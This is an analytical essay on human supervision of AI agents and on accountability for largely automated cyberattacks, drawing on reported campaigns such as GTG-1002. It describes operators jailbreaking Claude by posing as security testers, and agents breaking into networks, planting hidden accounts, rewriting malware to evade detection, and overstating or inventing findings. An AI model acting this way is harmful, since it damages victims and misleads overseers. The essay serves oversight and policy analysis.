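# Human-on-the-loop supervision of AI agents and accountability for largely automated cyberattacks

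## What does it mean for a person to be "on the loop"?

In human-on-the-loop supervision, a machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or redirect it. Engineers developed the idea in the 1960s for machines controlled from a distance and applied it to undersea robots in the 1970s. Armed forces adopted it for weapons that have to fire faster than anyone can approve each shot. The term now also describes one way of running software that breaks into computer networks. In some recent cyberattacks, AI agents carried out most of the steps while people chose the targets and approved a few decisions. In others, no person ordered the attack. Investigators, courts and governments then have to determine who did it and who is accountable, and much depends on what the people involved could see, decide and stop.

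An AI agent is a language model (the kind of software behind ChatGPT) that someone has given a goal and tools. It chooses and carries out its own steps towards that goal. The tools might let it run programs, read files or connect to other machines. After each step, the model uses the result to choose the next one. This cycle is the "loop", and a person may or may not have a part in it. An agent involves three parties: the developer, who built the model; the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work and gives it access; and the operator, the person who sets the task and supervises the agent, lawfully or not.

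### In, on and out of the loop

Suppose a freight company wants to know whether an intruder could get into its network. A security engineer asks an agent to survey the company's machines, look for weak points, check whether they are real, and write up the findings. Partway through, the agent finds a likely weak point in the payroll server.

When the engineer is in the loop, the software shows her a request for the next action and waits for her approval before touching the payroll server. When she is on the loop, the agent tests the server without waiting for approval, while she follows a live feed of its activity and can stop it or give it new instructions. When she is out of the loop, she starts the job on Friday evening, shuts her laptop and reads the results on Monday.

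The three arrangements differ in what happens when the person goes to lunch. If she is in the loop, the work waits for her approval. If she is on the loop, the work goes ahead because she hasn't objected. If she is out of the loop, her absence makes no difference.

Not all writers use these terms so strictly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) uses "human in the loop" much more broadly, to include people who give feedback, check output, make decisions or label data. By that definition, the engineer is arguably in the loop even on Monday morning. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) replaces "out of the loop" with "over the loop", which describes a person who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. The strict sense is more useful for questions of blame, because people can check a log to see whether somebody approved a particular action before it happened.

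According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, having a human in the loop approve actions is the strongest control but also the slowest, and people start approving requests without scrutiny when too many pile up. A human on the loop can monitor the system without slowing it down, but their vigilance fades, and they need some signal that separates bad actions from merely unusual ones. Review by a human over the loop scales well, but the reviewer learns of individual harms late.

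The same work calls approval of every action "impossible by construction" for an agent on a long task, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says much the same. This is slightly overstated. If the freight company's test runs to 2,000 actions and each approval takes a minute, the engineer could approve them all in a little over 33 hours. That would be wildly impractical, and she could not give 2,000 requests enough attention to make her approval worth having.

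So designers limit how often a person must approve an agent's actions. An approval gate is a point where an otherwise automated operation waits for a person's decision, and *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes three common ways of arranging human checks. The agent can pause before every action that might have serious consequences. It can act first, then wait for a person to inspect the result before continuing. Or it can run freely until it detects a sign of risk, such as sensitive data, an irreversible operation or low confidence, and then stop and ask. The deployer can configure these checks separately for each task and tool, so an agent's autonomy depends partly on the deployer's choices. The Singapore document recommends placing the checks according to how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is, and relaxing them as an agent proves reliable.

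Being on the loop describes a person's control over a machine, whatever the person wants from it, although most of this writing assumes an overseer who wants to prevent harm. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points out that the ordinary user of an agent is now also its overseer, because the agent asks the user for approval. In an attack, that user is the attacker. A criminal who watches the feed closely and steps in often is supervising the agent well, and this makes the victim worse off.

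### Supervisory control and the ten levels

Engineers use the term supervisory control for setting goals, monitoring and intervening while a machine performs the task. They wanted it for undersea work, for example, because by the 1970s divers were near the limit of the depths they could work at, and nobody knew how to build a fully autonomous robot to replace them. As a compromise, engineers put a modest computer on a remotely operated vehicle and let it handle short stretches of work alone. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, an operator could show a mechanical arm how to take a nut off a bolt, press a button, and watch the arm turn and tug until the nut came free. The operator could interrupt the arm by pressing a stop button or pulling on the control stick. The arm followed a list of commands that the operator had entered, whereas an AI agent writes its own list, which its operator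 may never read.

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control such vehicles at different degrees of automation. Their report is famous for a scale of ten levels. At level 1 the person does the whole job. These are the levels that matter most for agents:

- Level 5: the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
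- Level 6: the computer selects an action and tells the person in time to stop it; otherwise it goes ahead.
- Level 7: the computer does the job and then tells the person what it did.
- Level 10: the computer decides whether to act, and also whether to tell anyone.

The boundary between being in the loop and on the loop falls between levels 5 and 6. Level 7 is an awkward case. The freight company's engineer can stop the job, but her feed mostly shows steps the agent has already taken. She is therefore at level 7 for any single step, and stopping the job prevents only later steps.

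In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) rated automation separately for gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting, because a single rating for a whole system hides the differences between these functions. They also observed that automation changes the work people do as well as replacing some of it. In the approval-gate example, the engineer decides whether to test the payroll server, which puts the decision at level 5. But the agent gathered and analysed the information and wrote the summary on her screen. Her decision therefore rests entirely on what the agent supplied, and if the summary is wrong, her approval is a poor guide to what she meant to allow.

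Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, recalls in a 2020 paper on the website of the STS Roundtable that Sheridan was surprised to find the scale's levels "taken more seriously than were expected". Shneiderman objects that a single scale covers only cases in which more automation means less human control. Agents give this objection some support, because a deployer can hand an agent more of the work while also adding better logs and a faster stop button, and it is not obvious whether the system has then moved up or down the scale.

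### The Pentagon's definition

The best-known official definition of being on the loop comes from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), although the definition does not use the phrase. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". A human-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon system designed to give human operators "the ability to intervene and terminate engagements", including when the weapon fails, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

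Two days before the directive took effect, Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons into human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-out-of-the-loop. An on-the-loop weapon selects targets and uses force while an operator oversees it and can override it. Human Rights Watch (2013) matched this category to the Pentagon's human-supervised systems in its review of the directive.

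The 2023 edition of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* renamed the category "operator-supervised" and dropped "human" before "operator" throughout the definition. The change is small because, as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted, the new glossary still defines an operator as a person. President Trump has since ordered the department to update this edition, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

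Two features of the definition also apply to agents, the first being its time limit. A stop button satisfies the definition only if someone can use it before the unacceptable damage is done, so if an agent can wipe a database within a second of deciding to, a person reading a feed is only nominally on the loop. Human Rights Watch made the equivalent point about weapons and counted those with very thin supervision as "fully autonomous", even where a human was technically on the loop. The second feature is that the definition covers only what designers provided for, so a system can meet it even if its operator is asleep.

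The other feature is the dividing line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. A semi-autonomous system is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The weapon may do almost everything else itself, and the category includes "fire and forget" missiles that nobody steers after launch. A particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as a specific group, but a model of aircraft does not. By analogy, an agent that breaks into a company its operator named would be semi-autonomous, however many of the steps it chose, while an agent ordered to find any company with a certain weakness would be autonomous. The category also depends on what a weapon is "intended" to do and on its users' tactics, so the same hardware could fall into either category. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) treats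 the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means as a critical gap in Pentagon policy.

It can only be an analogy, because both editions exclude autonomous cyberspace systems. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of emerging capabilities policy, said in 2023 that other policies already covered cyber systems and the department saw no need to add them, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*.

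### Phases and steps

So far the engineer has held one position at a time, but real operations mix them. Suppose she divides the network test into four phases, approves the start of each, and lets the agent run in between, glancing at the feed when she has a moment. She is in the loop for the phases, on the loop for the steps within them, and effectively out of the loop during her lunch hour. All three descriptions are true of the same test, so anyone who wants to exaggerate or minimize her role can choose the one that suits them.

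The automation share of an operation, meaning the part that a machine does, also depends on what one counts. If a person gives four approvals and the agent takes 2,000 actions, the test is about 99.8 per cent automated. If the person spends two hours on a job that keeps the agent busy for forty, the share is about 95 per cent. If only the decisions to open a new phase count, the share is zero, because a person made all of them. The same ambiguity applies to GTG-1002, the espionage campaign that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in 2025, in which an agent did most of the work and people kept a few decisions.

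The errors a person can catch also depend on the level at which she supervises. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists seven positions a person might occupy, from setting the goal, through approving a plan or watching a stream of activity, to investigating afterwards, and each comes with different information. Someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a single command. The engineer might approve the phase "test the payroll server", which is harmless as she understands it, and never learn that the agent had the wrong address and was testing a supplier's machine.

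An agent can add more levels by delegating parts of its task to other agents. The Singapore document assigns oversight of the whole chain to whoever operates the layer that coordinates these agents. This is a sensible rule for companies, but it leaves open how much of the chain the operator can follow.

We therefore learn little from the claim that "a human was in the loop" unless we know which decisions the human made. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, quotes US military targeting doctrine from April 2026 that foresees a move from systems "in which a human initiates actions" to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The two statements are compatible because AI could still initiate actions that aren't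 considered critical, so the extent of human control depends on who decides what counts as critical.

### Responsibility, accountability, liability and attribution

People use these four words almost interchangeably after an attack, but one can easily apply without the others. Suppose the freight company's agent, running with the engineer on the loop, follows a connection out of the company's network into the supplier's warehouse system and deletes a week of records. A line recording this appears in the engineer's feed, but she does not recognise what it means.

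Moral responsibility concerns whether someone can fairly be blamed. The engineer missed the line, but if the feed was scrolling faster than anyone can read, blaming her may be unfair, and the manager who gave her the feed may deserve more of the blame. Accountability is the duty to explain what happened to somebody entitled to ask, and to accept the consequences. It often comes with a job, so the head of security may have to account to the board for a test that ran while he was on holiday. Liability is a legal matter that depends on the contract and the country's laws. The company may owe the supplier compensation even if nobody in it behaved badly, or owe nothing even if somebody did. Criminal liability is harder to establish, since most serious crimes require a particular state of mind, such as intention or recklessness.

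Attribution ties an act to an actor. The Sino-European Expert Working Group's *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025) distinguishes three kinds. Technical attribution establishes from evidence which machines, people or group carried out an attack. The supplier's investigators start with this kind, tracing the deletion to a server that the freight company rents. Political attribution is a government's decision to name a culprit, usually in public, and it may rest on intelligence that the government never discloses. Legal attribution is a finding, under legal rules, that conduct counts as the act of a particular state. The conduct can be that of the state's own organs, of bodies to which it has delegated governmental authority, or of private actors who follow its instructions or work under its direction or control.

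The working group stresses that only legal attribution can establish that a state has committed an internationally wrongful act. Investigators might identify every member of a hacking group by name and still have no evidence that a ministry directed them. International lawyers call the state's resulting legal position "state responsibility", which adds to the confusion because the term is closer in meaning to liability than to moral blame.

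An AI agent adds technical steps to the chain between a person and an attack's effects. A log can show that a particular model issued the command that deleted the records, but investigators need different evidence to establish who set the goal and whether that person foresaw anything like the deletion.

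## What did people still do in attacks that were mostly automated?

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed that somebody was using Claude Code, its agent for writing software, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic spent ten days tracing the activity and banned the accounts as it found them. It named the attackers GTG-1002 and concluded that they were a Chinese state-sponsored group. They had targeted roughly thirty technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes in some detail which work the agents did and which decisions people still made.

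### Six phases and three approvals

Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases, and people did most of the work in the first. They chose the targets and built a software framework around Claude Code that split an attack into small tasks, assigned them to several agents and tracked the results across sessions. They also had to deceive the model, because Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this sort of work. They claimed to be employees of legitimate security firms running defensive tests, and each small task looked harmless on its own. The people who approved later steps knew they were part of a break-in that had been presented to the agent as a defensive test.

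A person then entered a target, and the agents took over. In phase two they surveyed the target's systems without human guidance, often for several targets at once. In phase three they looked for weaknesses, wrote and tested code to exploit them, and wrote up their findings. In phase four they collected credentials (mostly usernames and passwords) from inside the network and worked out which systems each one opened. In phase five they searched databases, extracted records and sorted them by their value as intelligence. In phase six they kept files on everything they had found and done, so that one operator could take over from another. Anthropic saw signs that the group then passed its access on to other teams.

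People kept three kinds of approval during all this:

- moving from reconnaissance to exploitation, which is when the agents actually broke in
- using stolen credentials to reach further systems
- choosing what data to take and keep.

Each of these decisions was an approval gate, so a person was in the loop for them in the strict sense. But the agent did quite a lot of work before these approvals. In Anthropic's example, a person approved exploiting a weakness after the agent had found it, written the attack code and tested it, using the target's responses to confirm that the code would work.

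It is less clear when people had to approve the use of stolen credentials, because Anthropic describes this in two ways. In its overview, it says people authorised the use of the credentials to move through a network. In its account of phase four, it says they only reviewed the credentials and authorised access to "particularly sensitive systems". If the narrower description is right, the agents could use most of the stolen credentials without human approval.

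In Anthropic's example of a database theft, human approval came very late. The agent logged in, copied account details, created a hidden account through which the attackers could return, downloaded the results, sorted them and wrote a summary before a person reviewed it and approved the final list of what to take. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that keeps a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, interprets the earlier copying as staging, meaning that the agent gathered the data in one place before sending it out. If so, the approval was a real one, since the data had not yet left. But the agent had already made a lasting change to the victim's system by creating the hidden account, and Anthropic mentions no separate approval for that. Anthropic also does not say whether the people who built the framework had told the agents to do this every time or an agent chose to, which would affect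 what the operator can be said to have decided.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told the Wall Street Journal that the person came in at a few points to say things like "Yes, continue", "Don't continue" and "Oh, that doesn't look right, Claude, are you sure?" (reprinted in Technology Magazine, 2026). The last remark suggests that the person thought about at least some of the approvals.

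### The extortion case a few months earlier

Attackers had gradually handed more work to Claude during 2025. Klein told CyberScoop that in March they were still copying and pasting from chatbot conversations. By the summer, Anthropic had found a criminal who let Claude Code act directly on victims' networks. Anthropic (2025) called this practice "vibe hacking" when it disclosed the case that August. The criminal stole personal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in cryptocurrency (The Japan Times, 2025).

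In its November report, Anthropic contrasts this extortion scheme with the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. People were "very much in the loop" and directed the extortion operation, but they stepped in much less often in the espionage campaign, even though it was larger.

The two cases may differ less than this contrast suggests. Klein had told The Verge in August that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end" in the extortion case, according to OODA Loop. That is compatible with a human being in the loop, because a person can give directions every few minutes while the agent performs every step. The agent may well have done nearly all the hands-on work in both cases, but a person told it what to do next more often in the extortion case. Calling that case "in the loop" is also confusing, since GTG-1002 is the one with actual approval gates. Anthropic seems to mean something closer to a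 person actively directing the agent.

### What does "80 to 90 per cent" measure?

Anthropic's best-known claim about GTG-1002 is that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, but its publications differ on what that percentage measures. The full report applies it to "tactical operations" in one place and "all tactical work" in another, while attributing 10 to 20 per cent of "total effort" to people. Anthropic's blog post of the same title says the AI performed 80 to 90 per cent "of the campaign". People chose the targets and built the framework, which are part of the campaign but not of the tactical work.

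Anthropic says it based the estimate on the operation's tempo, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, but it doesn't show the calculation. It also doesn't identify any technical step inside a victim's network that a person carried out by hand. If people only supervised, the machine's share of tactical work should be close to 100 per cent, so the remaining 10 to 20 per cent presumably includes some of the supervision.

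The report does contain enough numbers for a rough check. Two tables set the agent's time beside the operator's:

- For finding and exploiting a weakness, the agent worked for 1 to 4 hours and the person for 2 to 10 minutes.
- For extracting a database, the agent worked for 2 to 6 hours and the person for 5 to 20 minutes.

People accounted for about 1 to 14 per cent of the total time spent by the person and the AI. The share ranges from about 0.8 per cent for a 2-minute approval and a 4-hour run (2/242) to about 14 per cent for a 10-minute approval and a 1-hour run (10/70). The figures in the database table give a similar range, from about 1.4 per cent (5/365) to 14 per cent (20/140).

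That range is wider than it needs to be, because its ends match short reviews with long runs and long reviews with short runs, but a long run probably produced more to read. If longer runs went with longer reviews, the four results are 3.2, 4.0, 4.0 and 5.3 per cent. About 3 to 5 per cent is therefore a better guess for these two tasks, well below Anthropic's 10 to 20 per cent. Both figures could still be right. The tables cover two stretches of an intrusion, and Anthropic's figure may include hours spent choosing targets, writing prompts and repairing the framework. Several agents could also work at the same time, in which case elapsed time understates how much the machines did.

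The human share is much smaller when measured by counting actions. The blog post, but not the full report, gives a figure for human decisions of "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". It also reports that the agents made thousands of requests at their peak. Even with only 1,000 requests, six decisions would equal 0.6 per cent of that number.

Anthropic seems to use "campaign" to mean the attack on one target, since it writes that operators began campaigns "by inputting a target", but the thousands of requests may have been spread over many targets. If all thirty targets went through six decisions each, a generous estimate of the human role, the agents would have had to make 18,000 requests to keep the 180 human decisions at 1 per cent. At two requests per second, a cautious reading of "multiple operations per second", that would have taken two and a half hours. So "under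 1 per cent" probably still holds, though a request might be as trivial as fetching one web page, which nobody would call a decision.

Counting only the decisions to go ahead reverses the result. People made nearly all of those decisions, since they chose every target and held the three approvals. Anthropic also writes in the report that the framework "autonomously progressed" through the phases up to the removal of data, which complicates this a little. Most likely, the software moved on by itself once someone had approved, but Anthropic doesn't say so explicitly.

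| What one counts | Human share in GTG-1002 |
|---|---|
| Actions (decisions against requests) | probably under 1 per cent |
| Time, in Anthropic's two examples | 1 to 14 per cent, most likely 3 to 5 |
| Effort, as Anthropic estimates it | 10 to 20 per cent |
| Decisions to go ahead | nearly all |

Human time or effort is the useful measure for estimating how many attackers a state needs to employ. Judging whether a person could have prevented the break-in requires looking at the decisions to go ahead. For that purpose, "80 to 90 per cent automated" is close to irrelevant, because the figure could be true whether a person approved every intrusion or was not supervising at all.

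### How far can one trust the account?

Almost everything known about GTG-1002 comes from Anthropic, and outsiders can check very little of it. Anthropic's report names no victims and contains no indicators of compromise, which are network addresses, file fingerprints and similar traces that other defenders could search for in their own records. *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun*, published in Just Security, takes the campaign seriously but mentions experts who wanted Anthropic to explain more of how the operation worked and to share details such as sample prompts. It also mentions outside researchers who doubted how effective the operation had been. MITRE's catalogue entry probably isn't independent confirmation, since its details match Anthropic's and nearly every line cites the same source.

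Early accounts exaggerated the attack. CyberScoop reported that the research said the group had breached at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic had said the group targeted about 30 and breached a few. Anthropic first gave the attack's speed as thousands of requests per second, then corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second. Technology Magazine was still printing the wrong figure in January 2026.

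This counts against some parts of the account more than others. Anthropic could see what people typed to Claude and what Claude did in response, so it was in a good position to know that the agents worked for long stretches between short human messages. It would be hard to get that badly wrong by accident. But Anthropic acknowledges that it can only see how people use its own model. Its records would not show an hour the attackers spent arguing about a target or trying a password by hand, so the operator's minutes in the two tables are more likely to be too low than too high.

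Anthropic may also have shaded the story to suit itself, since a dramatic attack is good publicity for a powerful model and the report ends by recommending AI for defence. But Anthropic also disclosed that its own product had broken into government agencies and volunteered that it had often performed badly, which seems unlikely in a report written mainly for publicity. The broad division of labour seems believable, but the percentages are best treated as one company's estimates.

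Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have obtained credentials that turned out not to work, and presented publicly available information as a discovery. Anthropic concludes that the attackers therefore had to check all claimed results carefully, and calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the tables. The longest review in the first table took ten minutes, which is not much time to check up to four hours of findings from a source known to make things up. The attackers may have checked the findings elsewhere, out of Anthropic's sight, in which case people did more of the work than it appears. They may have had other software check them. Or they may have checked poorly, approved some steps based on invented findings, and wasted their time. That would make human approval a weaker check than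 it appears, and would help explain why only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic's evidence doesn't show which of these happened.

### Automated is not the same as autonomous

Some of the argument over GTG-1002 is about the word "autonomous". Five months before Anthropic published its report, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) complained in *Cybersecurity AI* that the security industry was confusing it with "automated". Robotics, his field, has long distinguished the two. An automated machine carries out predefined tasks, like a factory robot that repeats the same weld, while an autonomous one has to adapt to situations its designers never planned for.

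Mayoral-Vilches proposes six levels for security tools, modelled on the levels for self-driving cars. At level 0 a person works without tools, and at level 1 a person makes every decision but uses software to carry it out. At level 2 a language model suggests a plan and a person executes it. A level 3 system can scan for weaknesses and exploit them in well-defined situations, but needs a person for unusual cases and validation. A level 4 system is meant to handle a whole security assessment with very little help. A level 5 system would need no people under any conditions, and in June 2025 he knew of none that had reached that level.

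He excludes a system from that top level if a person can veto it at any point. A system that can't continue until somebody clicks is at level 3 at most. His main example is XBOW, a tool advertised by its makers as "fully autonomous" and needing no human input. It had reached the top of a leaderboard for people who report security flaws, with 1,060 automatically generated findings, but company staff had reviewed the findings before submitting them.

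By this test GTG-1002 was at level 3, because its operators had to approve exploitation before it could continue. That rating is a useful corrective to headlines about AI hacking by itself. But the test combines whether a system can adapt with whether it needs permission, and these are better judged separately. The agents in GTG-1002 adapted a good deal. They worked out which passwords opened which systems and decided which stolen records were valuable, without anyone having written those steps down for them. If the attackers had removed the approval requirement, the operation would have ranked higher on the scale even though the agents would have been no more capable.

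It is also unclear how firm the levels are. Mayoral-Vilches places CAI, a tool his own company is developing, at level 4 even though it has a human supervisor, and he ranks competing tools below it or criticises their marketing. The scale was meant for legitimate security testers, and level 4 differs from level 3 partly in the ability to repair weaknesses, which a spy has no interest in doing.

Adaptation matters for accountability because the more an agent adapts, the harder its particular steps are for its operator to foresee. Requiring permission more often means that somebody has knowingly accepted more of those steps. In GTG-1002, the attackers foresaw few of the details but accepted all of the main stages.

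### Attacks that people have directed since

GTG-1002 was unusual, even among the misuse that Anthropic catches. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. More than two-thirds of the account holders used Claude to prepare for attacks, mostly by writing malicious software. Only 54 (6.5 per cent) used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. The researchers picked accounts with enough detail to analyse, so these aren't the proportions among all attackers, but they suggest that most criminals were still using AI as an assistant.

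The GTG-1002 attackers used 30 of the techniques in MITRE's catalogue. That was more than the median account's 16 but not exceptional, since several accounts that the researchers rated as low-risk used more than 30. The researchers thought GTG-1002 stood out because an agent linked the stages of the attack and chose what to do next, a behaviour that had no entry in MITRE's catalogue.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published ten months after the company's first report on GTG-1002, described several more campaigns. Anthropic had found the same way of working among every class of attacker it investigated, helped by free software that reproduces much of the framework GTG-1002's operators had to build themselves. CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) summarised the change as people becoming overseers more often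 than hands-on operators. People wanted the break-ins in all of these campaigns, unlike in attacks that no person ordered.

The clearest sign of a shrinking human role comes from GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal who had previously extorted hotel-booking and financial companies. In one of this criminal's systems, agents looked for weaknesses in a target's web applications and exploited them in the same run, without supervision. GTG-1002's operators had reserved the step from finding weaknesses to exploiting them for themselves. The criminal also attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, in a failed attempt to get access to an unreleased Claude model. People still had a part in choosing what the agents worked on. For another of the systems, the operator kept a file for each target that set out what the agents should cover.

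In other cases people kept making decisions but knew less about what they were deciding. Anthropic linked one set of break-ins, GTG-50014, to affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters. The operators would set a general goal, such as finding out what a stolen password could be used for, and leave the agents to examine the network, write programs and keep trying until they had finished. Anthropic found that very often the operator may not have understood the network. Such an operator has certainly chosen to steal, but may have little idea who the victims are. One affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In another part of that operation, which lasted about 34 hours, agents did nearly all the work of collecting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over forty organisations.

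The Russian espionage campaign GTG-20006 shows that automation can shift human work rather than eliminate it. Anthropic connects the group behind it with Midnight Blizzard, which the US government has linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service. A person chose each target. But when security software began to detect the group's malware, agents rewrote and retested it until it was no longer detected, and scheduled jobs renewed stolen access and collected data with no person involved. In the automated parts, the operators mostly returned to improve the agents' written instructions. They were deciding in advance how a whole class of actions would be carried out, whereas GTG-1002's operators had approved actions as they came up.

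GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates, divided the work differently again. Thirteen agents collected publicly available material on a timetable, and some of the group's research into software flaws carried on while its members were away. When the automated systems turned up a way into somebody's network, though, a person usually took part in the intrusion. At the other extreme of staffing was GTG-50029, a single French-speaking activist who pursued 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations and got inside at least 14 of them. (How many agents one person can really supervise is a separate problem.)

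The human role shrank in some places. At least one system no longer required a person's approval before exploitation, and a few tasks ran on a timer. But Anthropic found that people still made the decisions that mattered most to them, including which targets to pick, whether the results were any good and how to make money from them. Several of the most serious compromises came from operations in which a person directed every step, so a smaller human role didn't reliably mean a more serious attack.

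This evidence is not enough to measure the change, because Anthropic chose these cases for being notable and novel and gives no table of minutes for them like the two for GTG-1002. Anthropic's use of terms has also changed. In November 2025 it used "vibe hacking" as its example of people directing an attack closely, and it distinguished that case from GTG-1002 by saying that people were "in the loop". In September 2026 it compared the ShinyHunters break-ins to vibe hacking but also listed them among the most autonomous operations it had seen. It now described people as in the loop when they set targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen, both of which GTG-1002's operators had done.

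## How well can one person supervise many agents?

GTG-1002's operators often had agents working on several targets at once, and the activist behind GTG-50029 pursued 42 organisations alone. In robotics, *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) used the term "fan-out" for the number of robots that one person can effectively operate at once. Fan-out can be estimated from neglect time, which is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after the person turns away from it, and interaction time, which is how long the person then needs to set it going again.

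### The fan-out formula

Suppose an agent can work alone for 60 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of the engineer's time. During those 60 minutes she can attend to six other agents, so she can keep seven running, counting the first. In general:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

In Anthropic's example of GTG-1002 finding and exploiting a weakness, the agents worked for 1 to 4 hours and the operator for 2 to 10 minutes. Those times give a fan-out of 7 to 121 agents. The last column below adds an illustrative five minutes to each review for working out what the agent has been doing.

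| Agent works alone for | Each review takes | Fan-out | Fan-out with five more minutes per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 10 minutes | 7 | 5 |
| 60 minutes | 2 minutes | 31 | 9 |
| 240 minutes | 10 minutes | 25 | 17 |
| 240 minutes | 2 minutes | 121 | 35 |

If longer runs need longer reviews, as seems likely, one person can supervise 25 to 31 agents, or 9 to 17 with the extra five minutes.

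Most people fall far short of this because their agents don't work alone for hours. In Claude Code, the agent works for a median of around 45 seconds before stopping, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). A user who takes another 45 seconds to read the result and reply can keep two agents busy.

Neglect time also measures whether a machine is making progress on its task, not whether it is doing harm. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that appears effective because it is quickly approaching its target, until it has to back out of a dead end. The freight company's agent would look just as effective while testing the supplier's machines by mistake. A criminal can often ignore such an error because somebody else bears the damage. A lawful tester can't, so she has to return to each agent before it could do anything unacceptable. This shortens the neglect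 time, so she can run fewer agents than a careless attacker using the same software.

### Why the real number is lower

A supervisor with the maximum number of agents has no spare time. If 25 agents each run for four hours and then need ten minutes of the engineer's attention, she is busy for all 250 minutes of every cycle. This works only if the agents finish one at a time at regular intervals. If five finish together, the last one waits 40 minutes for her.

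In the simplest textbook model of a queue, requests arrive at random and vary a lot in length. If the supervisor is busy 80 per cent of the time, the average request waits for four times the length of an average review. If the supervisor is busy 95 per cent of the time, it waits for nineteen times the length of an average review. The model exaggerates the wait for a fixed group of agents, because an agent that is waiting makes no new requests. Queues can form even when the average workload is light. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on robots that learn to handle objects, estimates that ten robots would occupy a shared operator for only 8.5 to 31 per cent of the time, depending on the task, but several could still need help at once.

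A queue at an approval gate delays the operator's work. When the person is on the loop, agents keep acting while their actions wait for review, so a queue gives their mistakes more time to do damage.

The person also has to remember what each agent was doing. Olsen and Goodrich divide interaction into choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do, and telling it. They thought that understanding the situation probably did most to limit fan-out, the number of robots one person can control at once, however capable the robots were. Choosing which robot to help also gets harder as the number of robots grows. Their example is a security guard watching cameras on a screen. If the screen shows each camera in turn, a fast intruder can get past unseen. If it shows the cameras with the most movement, on a windy night it will mostly show trees.

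Oddly, the formula also gives a higher fan-out when supervision is worse. A person who needs one second to click "approve" could run 3,601 agents that each work for an hour. The formula counts that second as a complete interaction, whether or not the person read anything.

Experiments have produced much smaller numbers than 121. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* tested the idea on simulated robots in a search task. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) recounts that performance levelled off at about eight robots, although the plateau probably depends heavily on the task and some tasks may have none. The dissertation *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025) found the older formulas too optimistic because neglect time conflates what a robot can do with what a person does. For example, a nervous operator will check on an agent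 long before it needs attention.

### Attention, trust and practice

Fan-out is based on the assumption that a person who looks at an agent will see what is wrong. One good reason to doubt this is that attention fades when nothing happens. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked with the US Army's Patriot air defence system for more than 35 years, thinks it is unrealistic to expect sustained vigilance from people who monitor automation. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he quotes a general who described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

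Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how often people refuse a dangerous permission request. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

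The decline looks more like habit than fading vigilance, since the testers had to answer every request. Someone on the loop gets no such prompt and might do worse. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people at different points.

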